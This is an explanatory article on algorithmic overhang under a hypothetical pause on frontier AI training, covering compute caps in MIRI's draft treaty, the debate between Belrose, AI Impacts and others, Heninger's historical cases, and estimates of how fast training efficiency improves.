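# Algorithmic overhang during a pause on frontier AI training

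## What a compute pause stops and what it leaves running

A compute pause is a period when the law forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Its supporters want time to make advanced AI safe before companies build systems that nobody can control. The pause directly limits only the computing power used in training, so researchers may keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and factories may keep making chips. Algorithmic overhang refers to efficiency gains that researchers find during a pause but cannot yet apply at the forbidden scale. Opponents of a pause argue that these gains would cause a sudden jump in capability once the pause ended or somebody broke it.

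No compute pause is in force as of December 2026. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, use computing power to identify models for closer scrutiny, but they still allow developers to train models above their thresholds.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the automated process that adjusts them until the model does its tasks well. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Nvidia's H100 chip, now the field's standard reference for comparison, performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

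Training compute includes the run that produces the finished model but not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but probably used more compute in total to develop it, including experiments. A limit on the size of a single training run would not restrict the compute used for experiments.

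The second ingredient is algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure that trains it. The third is data, which matters more than the phrase "algorithmic progress" suggests. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the recent savings in training compute may have come from better data, including text written by other models. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Below, "algorithmic progress" includes both better methods and better data.

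A small example shows how to put a number on it. Suppose a laboratory needs 10^24 FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score on a test, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same score with half as much. The efficiency multiplier, the factor by which training compute for a fixed capability has fallen since a starting date, has gone from 1 to 2. The laboratory can pocket the saving. Or it can spend the full 10^24 FLOP on the new method and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2×10^24. That larger figure is the model's effective compute:

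effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

A method that halves the compute needed doubles effective compute. Three such methods multiply it by 8 if they work independently. The formula assumes that a method saves the same proportion in small runs and large ones, which the Epoch AI essay describes as a simplification.

A compute cap limits the physical compute used in training but not the algorithmic efficiency multiplier. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the multiplier has risen to 8, a law-abiding laboratory can train a model with up to 8×10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If the cap is then lifted and the laboratory has enough chips for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, its effective compute is 4×10^27 FLOP. The algorithmic overhang is the eightfold efficiency gain that the laboratory could not use at this larger scale during the pause.

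### Why the limit falls on compute

The main reason to cap compute alone, even if algorithms and data matter this much, is that inspectors can count chips but not ideas.

Training frontier models, the most capable of their day, takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The supply chain for these chips is very narrow. Nvidia designs the great majority of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they draw so much power. Even without a treaty, outsiders can roughly estimate how much computing capacity developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers. Nobody could produce a comparable account of their unpublished training methods. A new method can fit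 in a few pages of text, and a handful of people may be enough to find it.

Another advantage of compute is that a developer can state it before the run begins, so a compute limit lets a regulator step in before the dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They accept that compute is only an indirect measure of danger, but prefer it to tests of a model's abilities because such tests can miss kinds of failure the testers did not think of.

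### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary that envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. They call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

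The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exceptions that the coalition may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer must give them its code and access to its data. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had put the weights online, so a treaty could not recall them.

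The draft also bars anyone from keeping chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

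That leaves little room for cheating with a small legal cluster, but a larger illegal one would leave more. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They calculate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. The effectiveness of the hardware limit therefore depends on how well inspectors can find sites of that size.

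These limits are below present practice. The largest training run on public record is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5×10^26 FLOP. No exact figure is available for the Claude models, but according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has stated that most of the models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that this wording does not rule out a higher figure for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. The times in the last column are based on MIRI's assumptions about chip speed.

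| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 limit | Time on 16 H100s | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3×10^24 | 3 | 6 years | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5×10^24 | 5 | 10 years | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 21 | 42 years | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10^26 | up to 100 | up to 200 years | backslashN |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 500 | 1,000 years | Epoch AI |

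Many such figures are outsiders' estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could matter for the models near the top of the table, but not for a gap of a factor of several hundred.

A developer training a model from scratch under the MIRI limit would need an efficiency multiplier of 500, or about nine successive halvings of the compute required, to match Grok 4. Until then, efficiency gains would improve small models without raising the best available capability, and people would keep using the older, larger models. However, the compute limits by themselves still allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing large model, so a better method for that stage could raise the best available capability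 at once.

backslashN saw the Claude figure as a problem for any agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters, and the worry is reasonable. At the speeds above, 10,000 H100s could supply 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and the MIRI researchers expect intelligence services to find sites only down to roughly that size. Sixteen chips are still far too few for a frontier-scale run, but a cluster that a determined state could try to conceal may be large enough.

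### Three kinds of pause

People use the word "overhang" loosely. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, defines it as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A commenter on the post uses the word to mean that a model takes thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. When judging a pause, it helps to divide overhang in the AI Impacts sense into two kinds. Algorithmic overhang consists of unused efficiency gains. Hardware overhang consists of more or better chips that accumulate during the pause and become available for training when it ends. Which kind builds up depends on what the pause forbids.

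A pause that covers only large training runs lets algorithmic efficiency and computing hardware keep improving. By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency has grown severalfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising 2.5-fold a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. If a two-year pause had begun when Lee wrote and construction had continued as planned, the largest site at the end of the pause would have had about ten times the training capacity of the largest site at the start. It is debatable whether companies would keep building at that pace if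 they couldn't do large training runs.

The hardware and algorithmic overhangs multiply, so ten times the hardware and an eightfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would allow a training run with 80 times the effective compute.

A broader pause, on all capability research, forbids large training runs and any other work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. To the extent that people comply, the efficiency multiplier stops growing and no algorithmic overhang forms. The hardware overhang remains, because companies still want chips to run their existing models and could later use those chips for training.

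To stop both algorithmic progress and growth in the chip supply, a pause must cover research and chip production, and it must work. The MIRI draft comes close to this. It restricts research into training methods and better chips, and it lets the coalition cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces worn-out chips and permits modest growth. Scher and colleagues wanted that power so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. They keep a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case inspectors cannot track production.

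Al Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button combines limits on training with production quotas, export controls and a chip registry, but none of its listed mechanisms restricts research. If the quotas were tight enough, it would limit the hardware overhang while the algorithmic overhang grew. Other ways of slowing AI create much less overhang. AI Impacts gives two examples, making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas, and regards a cap on training compute as the central case in which an overhang might arise.

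But stopping production doesn't remove the chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one training run at the speeds the MIRI researchers assume, it would pass their 10^24 limit in about eleven minutes and match the training compute of Grok 4 in four days. A government that seized such a site and resumed training could get a large model quickly without either kind of overhang. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them, so that a country breaking the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and people would lose the use of the AI systems they already have.

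## The overhang argument and the replies to it

The overhang argument against a compute pause has four premises:

1. Research into more efficient training continues under the cap.
2. The efficiency gains that researchers find there also work in much larger training runs.
3. The cap ends suddenly, or somebody breaks it, and large-scale training quickly resumes.
4. A fast rise in AI capabilities is more dangerous than the same rise spread over several years.

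If the first three premises are true, a jump follows. Some supporters of a pause accept the first premise. Scher and colleagues, for example, write that limiting only computing power or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other. Premise 4 concerns danger, so people who agree about the size of the jump can still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

### Belrose and Bostrom

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made an early and much-debated version of the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She describes an overhang of chips. Most pause proposals at the time left hardware research alone, and she thought governments would find it hard to restrict because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause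 and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. She comes closest to algorithmic overhang when she predicts that laboratories would stay within the law by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

In defense of premise 4, Belrose argues that developers make AI safe by building a system, watching how it behaves and correcting it. If capabilities rise slowly, each system is only modestly more powerful than the one before, and developers can use older, well-tested AI to help check the new one. A jump in capabilities skips the intermediate systems and leaves developers less time to notice faults. She thinks such jumps account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend.

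She doubts that a gradual lift would fully solve the problem, since the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster during the phase-out than without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage a gradual lift, because the pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds algorithms to the overhang argument. The paper is about when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. Under many of his assumptions, the answer is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. In one, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so lifting it leads to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, and the world has missed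 the chance to get used to weaker AI. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until consumer-grade hardware is enough for dangerous AI, and nobody can control who builds it. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these scenarios and says his analysis of timing does not by itself imply a policy.

### Three conclusions

People use these premises to support three different conclusions, and they often shift between them. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it merely helps less than it seems to. A third, more modest conclusion is that anyone designing a pause must plan for the overhang.

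The modest conclusion requires only that the premises be reasonably likely and that the design of the pause make some difference to the jump. AI Impacts reaches this conclusion, advising anyone who proposes a ceiling on training compute to think about when it will end and what will follow. It suggests raising the ceiling gradually or auditing training runs for safety, rather than letting the ceiling simply expire, and a strong supporter of a pause can accept all of this.

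Anyone who concludes that a pause helps less than its length suggests must also show that faster progress afterward would cancel some of the delay. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in six years, and governments impose a four-year pause now. If the remaining progress takes three years after the pause instead of six, dangerous AI arrives in year seven, so the four-year pause has delayed it by one year.

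A pause does net harm only if the loss from having less time with nearly dangerous AI outweighs everything that people gain from the delay. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* breaks this condition into two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that capabilities rebound so fast after a pause that, when they reach a given level, researchers know less about alignment than they would have without the pause.

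The essay focuses on the speed of the rebound. Its author treats delay as the direct effect of a pause and the overhang as a side effect, and wants anyone who thinks the side effect is larger to show it. Belrose instead puts the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium. Placing the burden on either side doesn't show how large the two effects are.

Her own case that a pause would do net harm also relies on other arguments besides the overhang. She expects a pause to hold back alignment research and to push AI development underground or into countries with looser rules. She also fears that a body strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. In the discussion under her essay, she put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny, if a global pause worked, at roughly 30–40%. Someone who rejects these estimates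 could accept her whole account of the overhang and still favour a pause.

### Paths with and without a pause

Suppose the capability of the best AI normally rises by one level a year, but a four-year pause holds it at level 0. The table compares five possible paths to show what a jump would change.

| Path | Level just after the pause ends in year 4 | Year in which AI reaches level 6 | Years of active progress from level 0 to level 6 |
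|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause, then the old rate | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Pause, then twice the old rate until AI is back on trend | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Pause, then an immediate return to the trend | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Pause, then a jump above the trend | 5 | 5 | 1 |

An immediate return to the trend would bring four levels at once. But no level would come earlier than it would have without the pause, and level 2 would come two years later.

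Whether the pause helped would then depend on the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If that is level 3, the pause delays dangerous AI by a year, although people then face it with no experience of levels 1 and 2. If it is level 6, the pause does not delay dangerous AI and takes away most of the time that people would have had with weaker systems. Its only benefit in that case is whatever safety work people did in the meantime using older models.

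AI Impacts describes two simplified models at opposite extremes. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory catches up with it when a pause ends. In the other, a pause delays capabilities by exactly as long as it lasts. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, without saying where, and gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the laboratory did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better AI also brings in revenue, investment, staff and useful data, and it speeds up research. Laboratories would miss much of this during a pause.

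*Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and supporting infrastructure, so all three would improve more slowly. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, and using up the overhang might take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. The author cites a chip shortage during the 2023 boom. If manufacturers were cautious about expanding when demand was soaring, they would presumably be more cautious after a pause took away their largest customers' reason to buy.

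Several commenters disagreed, pointing out that a realistic pause would probably cover only the largest training runs. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. One commenter thought such a pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. This reply seems strong when applied to a cap on large training runs, but weaker when applied to a pause on all capability research.

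Another commenter multiplied gains from chips, algorithms and higher spending, and estimated that a three-year pause could end with a training run some 32,000 times larger. The estimate extends existing trends for three years, so if those trends are right, laboratories would make the same gains in that time without a pause. It implies a sudden return to the trend when the pause ends, but is not a reason to expect a jump above it.

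In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a laboratory could partly catch up after a pause. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so after a 12-month pause at the start it resumes with four times as much. By Gan's formula, it then needs about 11 months of research and finishes in month 23. Every milestone still comes later than it would have without the pause, but the delay shrinks from 12 months to about five.

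Gan then estimates how this changes the probability of catastrophe, which the scenario sets at 75% without a pause. In the model, an AI of a given capability poses some risk every month it exists, and each advance in capability adds a risk of its own. A pause at the start adds a year with a fairly weak AI, which is not very dangerous, and the laboratory then passes through the more dangerous levels in less time. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability, because the AI present during the wait is already more dangerous.

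The result depends on the assumption in Gan's model that an advance from one level to the next carries the same risk whether it takes a week or a year. If a faster advance carried more risk, catching up after the pause could make catastrophe more likely. Premise 4 effectively contradicts this assumption. Nobody has measured how this kind of risk varies with speed, and the scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Gan, the group itself warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast rise once the agreement ends.

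### Whether scarcity could push AI above the trend

Capabilities could overtake the old trend only if the pause itself caused progress that would not have happened otherwise. For example, a laboratory that cannot make its training runs bigger might put more effort into making them efficient.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts post, considered this and was sceptical. He thought that staff who work on larger training runs cannot easily switch to inventing better algorithms, and that a shortage of money does not hold algorithmic research back. If a laboratory could have made much faster algorithmic progress before the pause, it is hard to see why it didn't. He added that some algorithmic improvements depend on scale.

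A reader replied that this missed the point. Laboratories already work on algorithms, but researchers who expect twice as much computing power next year look for different methods from those who expect no more. The reader suspected that current methods are very inefficient because developers have focused on getting what they can from more compute, and that a cap might lead them to fundamentally better methods. The easiest methods to find under a cap would probably work only in small models. But if a few also worked well in large ones, laboratories could end up ahead of where steady growth in compute would have taken them.

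Stein-Perlman said he would be surprised if a search for fundamentally more efficient methods turned up ones that scaled better, and if laboratories were not already trying it. The reader offered as examples RWKV, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, and the slow move to less precise arithmetic, which saves computing power. RWKV costs less to run than a transformer, and the reader thought that laboratories were ignoring it because they could afford to. The reader also suggested that laboratories prefer small improvements that will probably work to large ones that probably won't.

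These examples are weak evidence for a jump above the trend. The reader conceded that RWKV, as far as they knew, saves computing power in running a model but not in training it, and that it might fail in very large models. Less precise arithmetic did spread, even though there was no cap. A scarcity effect would also have to outweigh the experience, revenue and computing power that laboratories lost during the pause. Nobody in the exchange had data on this. Stein-Perlman was not very confident and said that contrary opinions from people at major laboratories would change his mind.

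### Replies from supporters of a pause

The overhang argument assumes that the pause ends too early or that somebody breaks it. Supporters of a pause reply that it can last until the safety work is done. As AI Impacts points out, it does not matter how quickly laboratories could raise capabilities if the cap is stable and nobody can evade it. Some supporters add that a pause has failed if it lapses before experts agree that AI is safe, so the overhang is an argument against a failed pause. That is true, but governments considering a pause need to know how bad the failure would be.

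Past moratoriums have varied widely in length. Barnett (2023), in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, lists several brief ones, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Others, such as those on human cloning and on editing inherited human genes, have no end in sight. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became part of a treaty five years later. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether governments will ever lift these longer bans, unless the bans become impossible to enforce.

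A long compute pause is hard to enforce. If Premise 1 is right, training a dangerous model takes less and less computing power, so a fixed cap becomes easier to get around. AI Impacts also lists ways a cap could end suddenly. It might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or a government might abandon it in alarm at a rival's progress. A long pause avoids a plan to lift the cap early, but it leaves more time for one of these events to happen.

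Another reply accepts faster progress at the end in exchange for more time. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* considers the view that researchers will learn most in the last couple of years before superhuman AI. If that period was going to be short anyway, researchers would lose much time to an overhang only if laboratories used it up within months, or a year at most. The author thinks this is unlikely.

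In the discussion under Belrose's essay, Stein-Perlman wrote that he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, because he was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment but more optimistic that research on existing models would help with powerful ones. The value of time during a pause depends on whether that research helps, since researchers would mostly be waiting if it didn't.

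Belrose's evidence that alignment researchers would mostly wait during a pause comes from the years before 2020, when they had no general-purpose AI to study. In her view, their theoretical work achieved very little and may have misled the field. But she was imagining a pause that left researchers with GPT-4 or something weaker. A pause that began now would leave them with far more capable models, so the comparison is much weaker than it was when she wrote.

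In Gan's model, a pause that moves the freed computing power into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on how that research is assumed to work. If safety research achieves nothing, an early pause lowers the probability by less than five percentage points. These figures leave out any extra danger from speed, so someone who accepts premise 4 would have to lower them.

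Stein-Perlman also told Belrose that some pauses might never need to end. If a cap held AI just below the level where it becomes dangerous, better algorithms and more computing power for running each model could carry AI past that level while the cap stayed in place. Progress would continue without the cap suddenly being lifted, and people would have time to study each improvement.

This would avoid a jump, but AI would still become dangerous during the pause. Governments would also have to know where the dangerous level was, and Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict it. Progress also might not stay slow. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to do much of its own development could find more efficient algorithms faster and so make up for limits on hardware. If the pause began just below the dangerous level, developers might already have this kind of AI and be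 free to use it for research.

### Heninger's search for overhangs in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined whether other technologies had developed an overhang. He looked for a technology that was improving along a clear trend until an outside event, such as a war or a law, interrupted it. An important input, like a car's engine, had to keep improving during the interruption, and the better input then had to speed up progress and bring it back to the old trend.

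Heninger looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found no good ones. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and from a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of which track cost and production. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then allowed again.

The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. In the meantime engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of extremely rapid gains followed. The gains did not quite reach the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Heninger also notes that few people put much money into the record,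 and that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since their performance stalled and then quickly caught up with the trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as designers reached the limits of one type of machine and moved to another. Heninger excluded both cases because neither shows what happens when a government stops a technology.

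American Prohibition was an actual ban, which began in 1920 and was lifted in 1933. Industry improved a great deal in those years, and other countries went on making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans, and they tend to keep some restrictions after lifting them. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and the workers are slow to return. Makers of the input lose customers and improve it more slowly. He still considers an overhang plausible for AI, but thinks that if the ban ended at all, progress would more likely resume at the old rate or a slower one.

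His search gives good reason to doubt that bans normally end fully and suddenly. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if one did, because most of the several hundred graphs had no outside interruption followed by a complete restart and so could not have shown an overhang. Only a handful were real tests, and in one of them, the land speed record, progress did partly catch up.

Critics also objected that computing is different because its inputs keep improving. Chips would get cheaper during a pause, and designers would keep developing chips specialised for AI. Heninger replies that AI developers are among the main customers for such chips, so a pause would also slow progress in chips. Very fast cars, by contrast, were a negligible part of the market for jet engines. His reply is weaker if companies keep buying chips during a pause to run their existing models.

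A commenter on his study offered the closest parallel to algorithmic overhang. The naval treaties that followed the Washington conference of 1921–22 limited the size of warships, much as a compute cap limits the size of a training run. Navies looked for better performance within the limits, and aircraft kept improving. The treaty system ended in 1936. Counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full one, the commenter found that the number of American aircraft carriers rose more than eightfold between the start of the Second World War and 1945.

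Heninger looked for an overhang after the naval treaties. Data on total tonnage seemed to show one for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war with Japan, and would have built them without the treaties too. The war makes it impossible to tell how much of the growth came from designs and aircraft that had improved under the limits.

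## How fast training has become more efficient

Any estimate of an algorithmic overhang has to start from how fast training has become more efficient. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they measure how much models have improved, work out how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way. In most published estimates, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. This range is wide, and the difference compounds with every year a pause lasts.

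### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard historical estimate. It uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two from Wikipedia. Each result is a loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

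A model's loss falls when it has more parameters (another name for its weights) or trains on more text. Earlier experiments had produced a formula for this, known as a scaling law, and Ho and colleagues added the passage of time to it:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a reference date. The term with N is the error from having too small a model, and the term with D is the error from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The new elements are n and d. n is the yearly rate at which better methods make each parameter more effective, and d is the corresponding rate for each word of text.

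Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of n + d per year. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted the loss of held-out models well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

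According to Epoch AI, more compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in these models, and new algorithms for 5–40%. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason before it answers. Post-training has become far more important since 2023.

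Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. In reality some are ahead of others, and developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. If developers with weaker algorithms compensate by training on more data, the extra data will seem to help less than it does, because the weaker algorithms cancel some of the benefit. The formula will then attribute too little of the improvement over the years to data and too much to algorithms. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

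Whitfill doesn't know which pattern is more common, but one comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so if β is too small by a factor of nine, the rate is too high by the same factor. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years.

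Whitfill describes this as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. He also simulated the problem with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods were moderately correlated with using more data, and 93% when they were moderately correlated with using less. Those figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ, but the problem affects almost any estimate based on records of existing models instead of experiments.

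### Scher's estimate for 2023 to 2025

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) tried a simpler method on newer models. Aaron Scher, who wrote it and also led the writing of MIRI's draft treaty, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. He divided the index into levels five points apart. For each level, he fitted a line through every model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. The slope shows how fast the compute needed for that level has fallen.

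The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. At those rates, the compute needed for a given score halves every two to three months.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, did better on the tests with about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, one-eleventh as much. But the newer model reasons before it answers and generated about seven times as much text, so some of the computation had moved from training the model to running it.

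The method's weakness is that each line passes through only two to eight models, and the slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, but training can't have become ten times more efficient in a week.

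Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result. Many people believe that the developers of both models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah conceded that he had been wrong, but still thought this was a significant change from dropping two models.

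Scher's other reruns gave similar results. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the average was 47× and the median 13×. With every model that had any compute estimate, they were 55× and 70×. Some of the older index scores were estimates of unclear origin, so he also tried starting in July 2024, which gave about 70× and 17×.

These reruns show that the result doesn't depend on any one or two models, but they can't remove a bias that affects all recent models. Shah pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both make newer models look more capable for their compute than they are. Reasoning also lets developers use less compute in training by using more each time the model runs. Shah nevertheless agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall estimate is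 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

### A prediction for September 2026

Shah and Scher each predicted the least training compute that any model would have used to score at least 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. Shah predicted about 3×10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 6×10^22 to 10^24. Scher's central figure was 1.9×10^23.

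Nobody can score these predictions as written, because the index has changed too much. On 6 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best model a 63, so no model had reached 65 on that version. Artificial Analysis revised the index again on 4 September, and has revised it since. In August, Willison (2026) was impressed that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Alibaba model, had scored 52. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model a 20.

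Another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, places many benchmarks on one scale and allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists a score of 144 for that model. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the same score for a model that Alibaba released five months later, on 25 February 2026. Both models use only some of their parameters on any given piece of text. The Qwen model uses 3 billion at a time, whereas Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* lists 37 billion for DeepSeek's.

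If Alibaba trained on as much text as DeepSeek, it needed about a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, or 3×10^23 FLOP, which is Shah's central figure. The result stays within his range if Alibaba used anywhere from about 3 trillion to 56 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). So his prediction looks about right. Shah may even have been too cautious, since seven months remained for somebody to train such a model with even less compute.

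### Ho's best guess and later estimates

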